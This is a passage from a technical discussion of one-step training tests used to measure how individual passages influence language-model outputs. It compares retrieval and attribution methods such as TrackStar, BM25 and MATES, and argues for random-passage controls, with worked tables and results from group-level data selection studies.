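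| How the passages were retrieved | Average change, Wikipedia sentences | Average change, C4 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Known to state the fact | +0.52% | not tested |
| BM25, which matches words | +0.41% | +0.83% |
| Gecko, which compares text embeddings | +0.31% | +0.54% |
| TRAK | −0.02% | not tested |
| TrackStar, their gradient method | +0.90% | +2.11% |

Passages from TrackStar raised the probability more than sentences that state the fact. Chang and colleagues conclude that the text that most influences an answer is often not the text that supports it.

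Yu, Das and Xiong (2024), in *MATES*, used a similar step to choose training data while a model was still training. They trained the model for one step on a passage and measured how much its loss fell on LAMBADA, a word-prediction task. After doing this for tens of thousands of passages, they trained a small model to predict the drop in loss for the rest, and used its predictions to select a fifth of the available data for the next stage.

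Chang and colleagues subtract the probability the answer had before the training step, and Yu and colleagues do the same with the LAMBADA loss. Neither group subtracts the change that a step of training on random passages would cause.

### When the output before the step is enough

The training step on each passage starts from the same checkpoint, so the model's output before the step and any effect shared by all the steps cannot change how the passages rank. MATES's selection method depends only on the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score would not change which passages it selects.

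The effect of a random passage also cancels out of the difference between two retrieval methods, such as TrackStar's lead of 0.49 percentage points over BM25 on the Wikipedia sentences. But Chang and colleagues also report that TrackStar's passages had 2.2 times the effect of BM25's, and that ratio would change if both effects were measured relative to a random passage. It would be 3.3 if a random passage raised the probability by 0.2 points, and 1.8 if a random passage lowered it by the same amount.

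*LoRIF* supports using these steps to compare methods. Like *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, it trained on the highest-ranked passages together in one batch. Across all but one of the attribution methods it tested, the results closely followed a measure based on retraining with different subsets of the data. This agreement is about how the methods compare, so it does not show which result should count as no effect.

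Whether a score is positive or negative depends on where zero is set. Yu and colleagues found that the share of passages with a positive score was more than 20 percentage points higher for LAMBADA than for the other reference tasks they tried. They suggest that more of the data is beneficial for LAMBADA because the task resembles ordinary language-model training. But if every training step lowered the LAMBADA loss slightly, regardless of the passage, many useless passages would also have positive scores.

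Scores for different facts are not directly comparable either. TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability by 0.69% on average when the model already predicted the fact correctly, and by 1.42% when it did not. BM25's passages showed the same pattern, so part of a score reflects how much the answer's probability could still rise.

### What a random passage controls for

A step on one passage can change the model for reasons unrelated to that passage. Many optimisers also apply weight decay and momentum, a running average of earlier gradients. Eichin and colleagues give an exact formula for the change in the loss on a text $x$ during one step of AdamW:

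$$\ell(\theta_{s+1};x)-\ell(\theta_s;x)=\sum_{z\in B_s} I_z(x)+I_{\text{momentum}}(x)+I_{\text{decay}}(x).$$

The sum covers the passages in the batch $B_s$. Even if the batch contains only one passage, the before-and-after difference includes the other two effects.

To see the consequences in the four-number regression, suppose the investigator starts from $\theta=2$ and takes one step of size 0.1 on a single example, and momentum adds 0.2 to every step. The test output is $\theta$.

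| Example in the step | Change from before the step | Minus a step with no example | Minus the average over all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y=1$ | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| $y=2$ | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 |
| $y=3$ | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| $y=6$ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

All four examples seem to raise the prediction when the output after the step is compared with the output before it. Subtracting the result of a step with no example, which applies only the momentum, shows that $y=1$ lowers the prediction and $y=2$ has no effect. Subtracting the average result for randomly chosen examples makes the scores relative, as in mean subtraction, so $y=3$ scores zero even though it raises the prediction.

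A step with no passage is therefore the right control for testing whether training on a passage changed the answer at all. Random passages are better for testing whether the passage's content mattered, because they show how a step on any text of that kind would have changed the answer.

Chang and colleagues report no results for random passages, but TRAK provides a rough substitute. The sentences it retrieved almost never stated the fact, and training on them lowered the answer's probability by only 0.02%. Their optimiser also has no momentum, so the gains of 0.90% and 2.11% are unlikely to come mainly from the extra step. However, the sentences TRAK ranks highly are not a random sample. A proper control with random passages would take no more training steps than testing one more retrieval method.

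Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, used random passages as the control. They trained on the 10, 20 or 50 passages that their attribution method ranked highest, measured the change in log-probability, and subtracted the change that random passages produced. For four language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, the 12 differences ranged from −0.0125 to +0.0055, and 10 were negative. By the printed formula, a negative value means that the selected passages raised the log-probability less than random ones did, but Dagli and colleagues interpret negative values as success. They may have reversed the sign elsewhere. Even the largest difference corresponds to a change of about 1% in the probability. These differences are too small and inconsistent to show that the selected passages affected the models differently from random ones.

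*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) applies a one-step test to open-ended text and checks it against full retraining. Its measure is a "tail-patch absolute" score. If "absolute" means that the score ignores the direction of the change, random passages would also have positive scores, making a random control more important.

Comparing a passage with random ones cannot show which part of its content mattered. For the model's wrong answer that the word "Présent" is English, TrackStar's third-ranked passage consists mostly of the sentence "Sorry, this entry is only available in English and All Languages", repeated several times. A training step on this passage would probably raise the probability of "English" more than a step on a random one, but it might do so for every question about a language. An investigator could test this by taking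 the same step and measuring the probability of "English" as the answer to a different question about a language.

Even with these controls, a one-step test measures the effect of adding a passage, usually one the model has seen before. Matlin and colleagues warn that an estimate of the effect of one kind of change to the data does not justify conclusions about another, such as removing the passage from the original training set.

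### Random data as a control for whole groups

MATES has no random control for its individual steps, but Yu and colleagues compared the finished models with models trained on randomly selected text. At 410 million parameters, average accuracy on nine tasks was 45.8% with MATES and 44.5% with random data. At 1 billion parameters, it was 47.5% with MATES and 46.4% with random data. The models trained on the same number of tokens, so the difference must come from which text they saw or from noise between runs.

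MATES assumes that the value of a batch is the sum of the separate values of its passages. *Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining* (2025) relaxes this assumption by training on pairs of passages and learning how one changes the value of another. In *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, Jiao and Xiong (2026) tested the assumption on synthetic text written by other models. They built groups with almost the same average individual score, then measured the effect of training on each group. The effects varied much more than the individual scores predicted.

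They then trained models further on groups chosen by each kind of score or at random, for the same number of steps each time. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent. The pretraining experiments used a model with 400 million parameters, and the post-training experiments used reinforcement learning on a model with 1.5 billion.

| Training data | Pretraining, groups of 5,120 | Pretraining, groups of 10,240 | Post-training, groups of 128 | Post-training, groups of 512 |
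|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 29.6 | 29.6 | 32.9 | 32.9 |
| Random groups | 30.9 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 34.0 |
| Best average individual scores | 31.2 | 30.5 | 33.5 | 34.2 |
| Best group scores | 32.0 | 31.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 |

Training on data chosen by individual scores raised accuracy over the original model in all four experiments. Training on random groups also raised it, by 1.1 to 1.3 points, and did better than the individual scores in two of the four. Most of the gain from individual scores therefore came from training for longer on this kind of text.

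Selecting data by group scores beat random selection every time, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. The smallest gain could easily be noise, and most of the 1.1-point gain for groups of 5,120 comes from one reading test, SQuAD. The post-training gains of about 1 point are better evidence that the choice of data mattered.
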